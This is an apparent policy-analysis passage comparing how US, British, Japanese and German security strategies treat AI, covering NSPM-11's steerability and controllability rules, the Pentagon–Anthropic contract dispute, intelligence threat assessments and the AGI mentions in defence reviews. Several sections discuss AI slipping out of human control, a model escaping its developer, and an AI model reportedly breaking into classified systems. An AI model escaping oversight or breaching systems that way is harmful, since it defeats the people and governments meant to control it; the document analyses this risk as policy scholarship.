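The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from technical malfunctions, but its public orders never use the term. The annex may use it, or the drafters may have deleted a clause that did and kept the definition.

Congress has addressed advanced AI more directly than NSPM-11, which does not mention AGI. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, where senior officials will form policy on how to evaluate and govern advanced AI and AGI and reduce their risks.

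### The autonomous weapons directive and the other deadlines

Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, includes guidelines intended to make failures rarer and less harmful. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive sets up oversight of such weapons but no specific testing protocols for AI. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11 orders yearly reviews of the directive, which puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. These reviews could help the rules keep up with new models, but each one is also an opportunity to relax them.

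The 90-day deadline drew criticism. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon had sufficiently analyzed the dangers to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update by 3 September, or whether NSPM-11's other deadlines were met. The Pentagon's plans for fielding autonomous weapons are clearer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October for initial operations. The article does not mention a revised directive.

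Some evidence suggests that oversight has fallen behind adoption. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The article reports that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed and that nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished. The figures need some caution because the site is small and its account is second-hand.

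### Control over the machine and control over access

NSPM-11 uses the idea of control in two senses, one of which is people's power over the machine. The White House defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outputs and "take corrective action" when necessary. Together these come close to the opposite of loss of control, and the memorandum requires them of every AI technology the agencies adopt. It does not specify how steerable a system must be. If experts often cannot explain a model's outputs, as the Action Plan acknowledges, agencies will find it hard to show that a frontier model meets the requirement.

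Trump's memorandum on AI requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the memorandum to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a procurement-law label for cases where someone might sabotage or subvert a system the government buys.

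The government argues that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, argued in February that forces might get used to a company's models and then find them unavailable in an emergency. This is a fair worry about any system a military relies on in combat.

The case for Anthropic's limits is that a use can be lawful and still be unsafe or abusive. The Action Plan's own remarks on unpredictable models support caution about weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. An "any lawful use" standard protects Americans from surveillance only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote much of that law before AI could search millions of people's records cheaply. The supply-chain label is hard to justify unless Anthropic could interfere with models already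 in use, because refusing to sell a product for certain purposes is not sabotage.

Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (October 2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

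NSPM-11 reduces the need for such designations by letting agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Waivers last at most a year. The Pentagon has also widened its choice of suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House.

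NSPM-11 requires a developer to get the government's approval before changing a deployed model or switching it off. This could delay a fix if, for example, the developer discovers that the model ignores instructions in certain conditions. The delay would matter little if the agency using the model had engineers who could monitor and stop it themselves, but an agency that relies on the developer's expertise could be left running a faulty system.

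## AI in the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessments

In March 2026, the US intelligence agencies sent Congress their annual threat assessment. It gave AI more space than the 2024 edition had, and its own heading, but listed fewer specific ways AI could harm Americans. Three months later, NSPM-11 ordered the intelligence director to collect intelligence on threatening foreign AI.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

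The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community discussed AI mainly under "Disruptive Technology", a heading that also covered stealth materials and synthetic biology. The passage on AI is about 200 words long, and nearly a third of it is about drug discovery. The agencies warned of "unintended consequences", including deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. Most of these dangers are misuse rather than unintended consequences, since people usually make computer viruses and chemical weapons on purpose. The agencies also reported that Russia was making deepfakes and learning to "fool experts", and that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and weapons.

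In other parts of the 2024 edition, the agencies described Chinese military research on AI for missile guidance and target identification, and Beijing's experiments with generative AI in influence campaigns. They also expected governments to use generative AI against critics living abroad. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, called AI and biotechnology a major focus of the edition.

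The 2025 edition focused on US rivals. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies mentioned Russian deepfakes but did not describe their purpose or effects. They paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. They also described a Chinese strategy to replace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030".

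| Edition | Where AI appears | What rivals do with it | Main dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A shared heading on disruptive technology, and passages on China and Russia | Surveillance, weapons and influence campaigns (China); deepfakes (Russia) | Misinformation, computer viruses, chemical weapons, repression |
| 2025 | Passages on China and Russia | A plan to lead the world in AI (China); anti-drone warfare and deepfakes (Russia) | Rivals' progress |
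| 2026 | Its own heading, and brief mentions elsewhere | Adoption at scale and a plan to lead by 2030 (China) | Rivals' progress, autonomy in military and intelligence systems |

The passage on AI in the 2026 assessment no longer mentions deepfakes, AI-generated viruses, chemical weapons or repression. The agencies did not explain the change, and they had little reason to think these dangers had shrunk, because models had become much more capable in the meantime. Eight months before the assessment, the administration's AI Action Plan had recommended testing frontier models for cyber and chemical weapons risks.

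### The 2026 passage on AI

The 2026 assessment places its "Technological Challenges" chapter second, after the homeland and ahead of military, space and cyber threats. The chapter covers only AI and quantum computing. In it, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". The AI passage is about 370 words long, and nearly half of it is about American leadership, advanced chips and the countries trying to catch up.

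The agencies say the American lead in AI is driving other powers to build competing AI industries. Three pages later, they write that better satellites will "pose a security dilemma" to American competitors, a situation in which one country's protective steps make others feel less safe and respond in kind. They do not apply this idea to AI, although their remark about the American lead describes something similar.

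The two sentences on human control and the "risk of AI autonomy" total 42 words. One follows a remark on the popularity of generative AI, and the other ends a paragraph on targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis.

Neither sentence reads like an ordinary intelligence judgment. Elsewhere the agencies mark their estimates with "probably" or "almost certainly", but the AI passage contains neither. Calling human control "essential" is closer to advice than to an estimate of how likely people are to lose it.

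The agencies are more concrete about other technologies than about AI. They warn that a type of quantum computer not yet built could break the encryption protecting financial, medical and government records. In a later chapter on weapons of mass destruction, they write that advances in biotechnology could raise the potential for accidental releases of pathogens. These warnings cover both a hypothetical machine and accidents, but the agencies describe no comparable chain of events for AI.

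In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026), the intelligence director, told senators that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This wording treats the machines themselves as a possible threat, which is closer to the idea of loss of control than anything in the written assessment. However, she gave no example and may have meant only an enemy's autonomous weapons. She also warned that AI adoption at scale "poses serious risks", whereas the written assessment uses "adoption at scale" to describe China's progress.

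### Headlines about a top threat

The US intelligence agencies list their top concerns for the homeland in the coming year as transnational organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, major power competition, and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not on the list, although Defense One's headline called it "a top global threat" and The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* put it first.

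Both readings have some basis. The list covers only the homeland, and the agencies give no equivalent list for the whole world, so it could omit one of the gravest global dangers. AI could also count as part of major power competition. The agencies give AI a separate heading near the front and use the phrase "defining technology", which a journalist could take as signs of importance. But a technology can be important without being a threat, and the agencies largely describe AI as a field in which America leads and should keep leading.

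Defense One's article is more careful than its headline, describing AI as a "major subtheme" that shapes the threats from hostile states and terrorist groups. The Defense Post reports a warning that adversaries are using AI to increase their military power, cyber capabilities and global influence. The assessment only loosely supports that warning. The agencies say that China has adopted AI widely, but they do not identify which armies have used it for targeting, and their section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

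In 2024 the agencies said that the order of topics did not necessarily show their relative importance. The 2026 edition has no such statement, and Gabbard told senators that the agencies were following the "structure of priorities" in the president's National Security Strategy. Readers could therefore take AI's early position in the 2026 edition as a sign of its importance.

### A one-year horizon

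The agencies limit the assessment to the most direct and serious threats, primarily during the next year, but allow for cases where early attention could prevent something worse. This focus suits a report that helps officials decide what to watch now, but it makes it harder to include dangers that build slowly, or that are unlikely in any given year but would be disastrous. An analyst who feared that people might lose control of an advanced AI system in 2029 would have to show why the problem needed attention in 2026.

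The time limit does not fully explain why the agencies write so little about AI's dangers, because they look beyond it on other subjects. They project that the number of missiles threatening the homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Missile programmes are probably easier to forecast, since they need factories and test flights that satellites can see. The agencies have much less experience judging whether a future AI model will follow instructions.

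The assessments' focus on foreign threats is another likely reason. American companies build many of the most capable models, and if one of those models escaped its operators' control, the danger would begin inside the United States, at a company that American intelligence agencies do not normally spy on. A report on worldwide threats is unlikely to include that warning, even if officials take the possibility seriously.

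### Disinformation and the president's priorities

Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy in the 2026 assessment or at the Senate hearing on it. Officials had discussed these uses at the equivalent hearing in 2024. William Burns, then the CIA director, said threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, then the intelligence director, said Russia was using AI in its influence efforts in Ukraine.

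The 2026 edition lists disinformation among Russia's tools, but the agencies do not connect it to AI. They mention "realistic video and audio" only as examples of what generative models can produce.

The gap is part of a wider omission of foreign threats to American elections, the first in nearly a decade according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). Mark Warner, the Senate intelligence committee's top Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she meant that no such threat to the 2026 midterms existed. She answered that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence showing one. The Record reports that she also told him the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats". Warner concluded that the intelligence community was "no longer being allowed to speak", according to the Augusta Free Press.

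Gabbard's reply only partly answers the criticism. Agencies can adopt a president's ranking of subjects without changing their assessment of any of them, but when they omit a subject, Congress and the public do not get their assessment of it.

Six weeks later, a senator asked General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, for a judgment on elections. Rudd said that foreign interference in the coming elections was "reasonable to expect", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026). At least one agency head therefore saw a threat that the assessment leaves out, although Rudd did not mention AI in that answer.

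The evidence that politics shaped the AI passage is circumstantial. Defense One points out that the Republican party and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content and closed a State Department office that worked on misinformation. Senators also accused Gabbard of avoiding statements on Iran's nuclear programme that would contradict the president. She said she had skipped parts of her prepared remarks because time was short. These facts make political influence on the AI passage plausible but do not rule out an ordinary decision to shorten it.

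### Hacking and Claude Mythos

The written section on cyber threats does not mention AI, but Gabbard's testimony partly made up for this. She said that AI would probably accelerate those threats and that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster. Her example was an operation in August 2025 in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. Defense One says China ran the operation, but Gabbard did not name a country in her statement as delivered.

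The National Interest (2026) gives the assessment's analysis of cyber threats a strong grade overall but criticises the agencies for hedging about specific operations adversaries are already conducting.

Within weeks of the assessment's release, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models that drew senators' attention to AI hacking. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos, can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

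On 28 April Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI "accelerates the entire attack lifecycle". She said the pace of attacks now challenges the country's ability to react and their scale overwhelms its defenses. She added that innovation had made advanced hacking easier to take up and had blurred the line between states and other attackers. She called for getting the same tools to American forces urgently. At the same hearing Senator Elissa Slotkin argued that the Pentagon should use Mythos to find gaps in its own security, according to Defense Daily's *Slotkin*.

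Warner said Rudd had told him privately that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Social media users then presented this as the NSA's confirmation of a breach. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* rejects that version because the NSA had made no official statement. The blogger thinks Rudd was describing an authorised test on replicas of the systems. This is more plausible than an uncontrolled attack on live networks, but it is an inference, since Warner's quoted words do not mention a test.

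If Rudd did mean a test, his remark is a warning about misuse, because a hostile state or criminal gang with a similar model could attack networks much faster than before. It would not be evidence of loss of control, since the testers would have told the model to break in. The result would be more worrying if the replicas closely matched the real systems, the testers gave the model little access at the start, and someone was trying to stop it. Warner's quoted account gives none of these details.

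## AI in British security and defence reviews

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos and confirmed that the model could find previously unknown weaknesses in software. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, described the test in a speech that Caithness Business published in full as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). The institute belongs to her department, not to the Ministry of Defence or the intelligence agencies.

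Britain's security and defence reviews present AI mostly as something the country needs to have, use and not depend on others for. People who follow AI policy often describe Britain as more open than the United States about catastrophic risk, which is true of some ministers and the head of MI5, the domestic security service, but much less true of the reviews.

### The Integrated Review and a warning from other departments

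The UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), or Integrated Review, covers security, defence, development and foreign policy. It treats AI mainly as a British strength. A one-paragraph case study credits home-grown research and start-ups with giving the country an early lead, and cites a partnership of nearly £1 billion between government, industry and universities. The review anticipates military and intelligence uses of AI, including in autonomy, cyber security and logistics. The government also promises to review the country's AI needs for the next decade so that the UK "stays ahead of growing international competition".

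The review came with at least £6.6 billion for defence research over four years. It lists space, directed energy weapons and fast missiles as examples of what the money would fund, and Army Technology reports that AI research would also benefit. No separate figure for AI appears alongside these examples.

The 2021 Integrated Review describes dangers from technology in general. It expects more disinformation, wider surveillance, new openings for cyberattack and a growing gap between what technology makes possible and what international rules cover. It calls another pandemic "a realistic possibility" and says a terrorist group is likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030, but its passages on AI contain no comparable estimate.

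Later the same year, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) warned about AI itself. It said the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI with aims that people do not share. It added that the government's first concern was the effect of existing systems, but that it would watch how the technology developed and try to steer it in a "human-aligned direction".

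That strategy came from the business and digital departments and their Office for AI. Its stated aim, in the subtitle, was to make Britain "a global AI superpower", so even this warning was part of a plan for economic advantage. The warning was probably included because of which departments produced the strategy. People who draft security reviews start from hostile states and groups, which makes it hard to fit in a machine that goes wrong without an enemy behind it. A department that promotes a technology has more reason to ask whether it will do what people want. But neither department set military requirements or intelligence priorities, so the warning did not commit the people who did.

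The Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy in June 2022. It aimed to make the armed forces "AI ready" and to adopt the technology at speed and scale, with help from a new Defence AI Centre. A companion policy dealt with unreliable and biased systems. The ministry also promised that people would keep political control of British nuclear weapons, however it used AI in the systems around them. This commitment is firm, but it reserves only one decision for people and does not address AI that they can no longer stop.

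The 2023 Refresh of the Integrated Review named AI as one of five priority technologies. Continuity between the British reviews is unsurprising because, according to the Hoover Institution, the historian John Bew wrote the 2021 review and the 2023 Refresh, then led production of the 2025 National Security Strategy under a different party's government.

### The Strategic Defence Review of 2025

Keir Starmer's government appointed three outsiders to carry out its defence review: former NATO secretary general George Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and foreign policy expert Fiona Hill. The UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) falls between an official review and a commissioned study, because the reviewers wrote it but worked closely with the Ministry of Defence, and ministers accepted all 62 of their recommendations.

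The 2025 Strategic Defence Review calls for the armed forces to move towards AI and autonomy as "an immediate priority". Its central project is a digital "targeting web" that connects sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the services. For example, a sensor on a ship or in space might spot a target, and AI would inform the choice of an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation to disable it. Ministers promised more than £1 billion to integrate the forces through this web, which they want in 2027.

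Other recommendations also have dates or money attached:

- a protected Defence AI Investment Fund, for which the reviewers give no amount;
- a centre for uncrewed systems, with a first version running by February 2026;
- a group of "Digital Warfighters" to deploy alongside ordinary troops, by July 2026;
- the automation of a fifth of personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028;
- a defence innovation body with at least £400 million a year, which covers much more than AI.

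The reviewers expect AI to help make cyber threats harder to counter. They warn that technology is outpacing regulation and that Britain's competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". This concern fits the category of rivals' use that this report applies to the American documents.

Unlike the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, the review also mentions AGI. In a list of technologies that are changing warfare, the reviewers write that forecasts of its arrival are "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence". A note defines AGI as AI that can, unaided, understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations as well as or better than people. The chapter on digital systems gives preparing for AGI's "profound potential impact" as one reason to prioritise funding for data and networks.

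The defence review officially recognises that AGI may come soon, but the reviewers do not explain the implications. The second passage suggests they see AGI as a capability the forces must be ready to use. Neither passage mentions that people might fail to control it. The reviewers are far more explicit about engineering biology, which they say offers "avenues for enormous harm", including new pathogens.

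The review also gives too little attention to ordinary failure. It does address the digital systems beneath the targeting web, calling the ministry's current level of cyber risk "intolerable" and asking for a report on whether critical data flows are dependable. But its description of the web does not cover what happens if the AI identifies the wrong target, or when a "decider" has to be a person. It calls for systems that make decisions "at machine-speed", which leaves people less time to catch a mistake. The ministry already had a policy on responsible AI, and a review of the whole of defence could not repeat every safeguard, but it could have set a deadline for testing AI, as it did for so many uses of AI.

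*The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the review strong on rhetoric and describes its ideas as a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", a theory popular in the 1990s that sensors, networks and precision weapons would transform war. Like the review, that theory focused on what the technology would do when it worked. Kenneth Payne's *AI Technologies and National Security*, a briefing from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, addresses failure more directly. It lists "unintended consequences in warfare" among AI's risks and asks how to mitigate them as AI takes on more decisions.

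### The National Security Strategy of 2025

The UK Government published its *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) three weeks after the defence review. The strategy has three parts, on security at home, strength abroad and "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", meaning things Britain can do for itself and fields where it can gain an edge over larger powers. Most of the material on AI concerns the third part.

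According to *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025), by the British technology trade body techUK, the government's security agenda for AI is to build national capacity, speed up adoption in key sectors and improve understanding of the security risks. Most of the detail concerns the first two aims. The government plans to expand the country's own computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, set up AI Growth Zones for data centres and create a fund to help industries adopt AI. On risk, it promises to maintain the AI Security Institute and help it retain staff, support independent companies that check AI systems, and develop the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

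The strategy therefore addresses AI risk and has an institution to work on it, which is more than the White House offered in December 2025. But techUK's account of the strategy does not mention AGI or people losing control of a system. The launch also treated AI as an industry to build. The BBC's *UK must prepare for war scenario, government warns* reports that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the strategy to the Commons, listed AI with shipbuilding and nuclear power as capabilities to strengthen. He treated biology as a danger to defend against, announcing £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres.

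Ministers' later accounts of progress have a similar emphasis. In September 2025, when an MP asked how the strategy was being implemented, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan cited the twentyfold increase in public computing, a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and research through the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025). When he was asked in October what recent progress he had made on the security agenda for AI, he referred the questioner to his September answer.

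Experts at RUSI criticised the strategy for other reasons. In *National Security Strategy: RUSI Reaction*, Neil Melvin finds it "light" on what its difficult choices will mean in practice, and Matthew Savill sees no urgency about investment to match its dark tone. Louise Marie Hurel, who works on cyber and technology, sees little new direction for cyber policy. None of the six contributors discusses AI, so they put little pressure on the government to say more about its dangers.

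### MI5 and the answer on misalignment

The clearest British statement on loss of control came from the Home Office. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, spoke about the potential risks of autonomous AI on 16 October 2025, and a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of his remarks. Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November that AI strengthens national security but that "its misuse or loss of control poses serious risks", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He attributed the point to McCallum and did not dispute it.

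Besides endorsing a warning, Hanson said the Home Office was working with the intelligence agencies, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, to assess threats and shape policy. The work included ensuring that AI systems "align with human values and operator intent". He also mentioned tests of advanced models for harmful capabilities, and closer work between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

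Hanson treated misalignment as a security problem for the government to reduce, whereas Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon two months later that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

His four-paragraph answer is limited as evidence because it gives no scenario, likelihood or timetable, and it mentions loss of control in the same clause as misuse. It also refers to "ensuring" alignment, which no one can currently do. Nevertheless, a security minister put loss of control on the parliamentary record and named the bodies working on it. Four years earlier, only departments concerned with business and technology had given the equivalent warning.

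### Whether Britain is more open than the United States

The table shows where AGI and loss of control appear in the main British texts.

| Text | Who wrote it | AGI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Review, case study on AI (2021) | Prime minister's team | No | No |
| National AI Strategy (2021) | Business and digital departments | Yes | Yes, as "non-aligned" AGI |
| Defence review, technology and digital chapters (2025) | Outside reviewers | Yes | No |
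| Lords answer (2025) | Home Office | No | Yes |
| Kendall's speech at RUSI (2026) | Technology secretary | No | No |

Only the 2021 text that was not a security review discusses AGI and control together. In 2025 the defence reviewers expected AGI but did not discuss how it would be controlled. The Home Office did discuss control of AI that year, without mentioning AGI. Neither explicitly raised the concern that a system as capable as people might escape human direction.

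Britain's security and defence strategies are somewhat more open than the Trump administration's, chiefly because Britain's 2025 security strategy includes work on risk and its defence review names AGI. The two countries' intelligence chiefs differ less, since Tulsi Gabbard's call for people to stay in control of machines is close to McCallum's subject. The difference is that a British minister followed up by describing what the government was doing.

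The tests for autonomous malicious behaviour ordered in Joe Biden's Memorandum 25 are more specific about how control of AI might fail than the British passages on AGI or the Lords answer. Britain's lead in documents issued from within the security system therefore owes much to what the US government later dropped. Britain has a stronger claim to lead through its AI Security Institute and papers from outside the reviews, such as the government's 2023 study of frontier AI risks.

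### Dependence on other countries' AI

British ministers most readily describe the danger that someone else will control the AI Britain relies on. This worry has changed since 2021, when the Integrated Review introduced an "own-collaborate-access" framework for the government to decide whether to lead in a technology, develop it with partners or acquire it from others. One reason to build a capability at home was that "future dependence on non-allied sources of supply" might carry unacceptable risks, whereas relying on allies seemed acceptable.

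In a written answer reported by George Allison of the UK Defence Journal, defence minister Luke Pollard said that the concentration of AI development in "a small number of overseas jurisdictions" made it harder to balance the capabilities Britain wants with the "assurance and freedom of action" it needs. He did not name the jurisdictions, but one of them must be the United States, Britain's closest ally. He proposed cooperating with allies, working with industry, and investing in British capability and skills.

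This concern has a sound military basis. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed that even the American government can disagree with a supplier about how to use a model. Britain would be in a weaker position, because both the supplier and the government with the most power over that supplier would be foreign. Safety work has the same weakness, since the AI Security Institute can test a foreign company's model before release only if the company gives it access.

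The government accepts that full independence is unrealistic. According to techUK, the 2025 strategy aims for a baseline of British capability and, beyond that, a stronger position within an international network. It is less clear what the baseline should include. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, reported in March 2026 that the government had no agreed, written definition of a sovereign capability. It also found a gap between the strategy's commitments and the plans for delivering them.

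Defining AI sovereignty would change what the government buys. If it means owning everything from chips to models, £500 million will cover little of the cost. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, suggested to the committee that it could mean the ability to develop, host, understand, test and govern AI systems. Under that definition, staff who can find a dangerous fault in an American model count as a sovereign capability, as do British data centres.

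The committee wants Britain to plan for a security relationship that depends less on the United States for nuclear, intelligence and conventional capabilities. The minister responsible for the strategy did not accept that the relationship needed "de-risking". Both positions are reasonable given their roles, because a minister who talks publicly about planning for an ally's withdrawal may make it more likely.

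Kendall made the argument most fully at RUSI on 28 April 2026. She called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and said that five companies, which she did not name, control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. Her figure concerns corporate control, whereas Pollard's warning concerned countries. A treaty or a close alliance might reassure Britain about a foreign government, but would do less to protect it from a company that changes its terms.

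Her answer was to make Britain "a keystone in the global tech architecture", so useful in a few fields that others could not exclude it. She promised more support for British AI companies, a government plan for AI hardware, and closer work with other middle powers, countries with influence but without the resources of the United States or China. Much of the money was not new. Narayan had cited the £500 million for Sovereign AI seven months earlier, and the £400 million she credited to the Ministry of Defence appears to be the innovation budget from the defence review.

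This still treats AI as a competition, but from the position of a country that cannot expect to come first. American strategists want to lead and fear that China will catch up, whereas Kendall wanted Britain to have leverage and feared it would have none. She often used "control" to mean a country's or company's control over technology, but never people's control over a machine. She valued safety partly because it was a British speciality that other governments would want. She planned to publish model-testing guidance in July through the international network of AI security institutes, which Britain chairs.

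Kendall also rejected calls to pause AI development, including calls in Parliament, as "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. She argued that other nations would go on exploiting the technology to Britain's disadvantage. This is a good argument against Britain stopping alone, since a British pause would halt little of the world's most advanced work, but it does not address a pause agreed among the leading countries. Her own figure counts in favour of an agreed pause, because limits are easier to negotiate and check when five companies hold most of the computing power.

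## AI in the strategies of Japan, Germany, France, India and other states

Few governments can expect to lead the world in AI. The rest tend to write more about dependence on suppliers, disinformation and autonomous weapons than about winning a race. In December 2022 Japan's government set out to secure the "indispensability of its technologies", so that other countries would need what Japan makes. Liz Kendall later expressed a similar hope of making Britain too useful to exclude.

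NATO's Strategic Concept and France's 2022 review came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Japan's strategy came out so soon afterwards that it is very unlikely to reflect the release. The German strategy of 2023, France's 2025 review and the main Indian, Australian, Canadian and South Korean texts came later.

### Japan's single mention of AI

Japan's cabinet approved the *National Security Strategy of Japan* on 16 December 2022. The 36-page document mentions AI once, in a passage on intelligence. Analysts are to combine satellite images, intercepted signals, human sources and public material, with help from "new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI)". This is expected to improve the analysis provided to the departments that make policy.

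The strategy does not mention AI in any of the threats it describes. The government calls China "the greatest strategic challenge" to Japan's peace and security, but its passage on China covers missiles, ships and economic pressure. On technology in general, the government accuses unnamed states of stealing research from companies and universities for military use. It also expects attackers to spread disinformation before an armed attack. A passage reproduced by IMR Media, a defence publisher, and apparently taken from Japanese official material, does describe China as building its military power around uncrewed systems that use AI.

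The strategy does not discuss accidents or loss of control. The nearest it comes is a promise to take part in "rule-making, including on the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", but the government does not say what the rules should be.

Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 describes climate change and infectious disease as dangers that put "the very existence of humankind at risk", and attaches policies to both, including a 46 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. It does not list AI with them, though it could have if officials had thought AI belonged there. But few governments had considered whether AI posed such a danger by then, so the omission is weak evidence of what Japanese officials believe now.

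Several of the strategy's measures do not mention AI but could support it. The government planned to match the defence ministry's research needs with work in other ministries, invest in next-generation chips and acquire more uncrewed equipment. It also planned a new structure to collect and analyse disinformation from abroad. These measures were part of a military expansion that was to bring defence and related spending to 2 percent of GDP in the 2027 fiscal year.

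### The Japanese revision due in December 2026

Japan meant its 2022 strategy to last about a decade but is replacing it after four years. *Japan’s national security*, a collection from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes the early revision to the worsening security situation around Japan. It expects the new strategy in December 2026, together with a new defence strategy and a military procurement programme. The revision had not appeared by 5 December, when 李 (2026) reported in *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”*, published on a Chinese state news site, that Japan still intended to finish within the year.

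The government presented part of its plan to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party on 11 November. Its central idea is "collective resilience", which means reducing reliance on China for minerals, energy and food, according to The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy, analysts warn* (2026). *日本政府计划将“集体韧性”写入安保战略 进一步恶化地区环境* (2026), on the Beijing news site 千龙网, carries a report by China's state broadcaster that relays further details from the Japanese press. Japan reportedly plans to develop AI and quantum technology with other countries, and wants to use AI to gather, analyse and distribute information to prepare for "cognitive warfare", the contest to influence what people in other countries believe.

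The new plan would be a substantial change from 2022, when AI was meant to help Japanese officials understand events abroad. It would now also help them persuade foreigners. Meng Mingming, a Japan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the broadcaster that Tokyo wants to "poison" international opinion and that AI makes the risks harder to control. The broadcaster is a Chinese state outlet and therefore not a neutral source, and the reported plan does not mention spreading falsehoods. But a system that can recognise a persuasive false story can probably also help to write one, so the final text will need to limit such use if Japan wants to answer the charge.

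Japan's ambitions for its AI industry have also grown. The headline of a Nippon.com report, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), describes a goal of ranking third. That goal gives Japan reasons to cooperate with the United States, which ranks first.

### German sovereignty and a ban on uncontrolled weapons

Germany published its first *National Security Strategy* in June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's release. Its chapters on defence, the economy, technology and cybersecurity together mention AI only once. The government promises to keep its cybersecurity research focused on "technological revolutions, such as artificial intelligence", along with quantum computing, quantum cryptography and speech recognition. It expects this research to improve protection against cyberattacks.

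The strategy devotes much more space to who controls technology. The government calls "technological and digital sovereignty" an essential part of security and defines it as the ability to use key technologies, and help shape them internationally, in line with German values. It is concerned about "one-sided dependencies", citing the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which showed how quickly reliance on foreign chips, medical goods or energy can become dangerous.

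The government does not say which country's technology it worries about. China is an obvious candidate, since the government calls it a "partner, competitor and systemic rival", but the argument also applies to American cloud services and AI models. By not naming a supplier, the government can prepare for dependence on American companies without accusing an ally it relies on for military protection.

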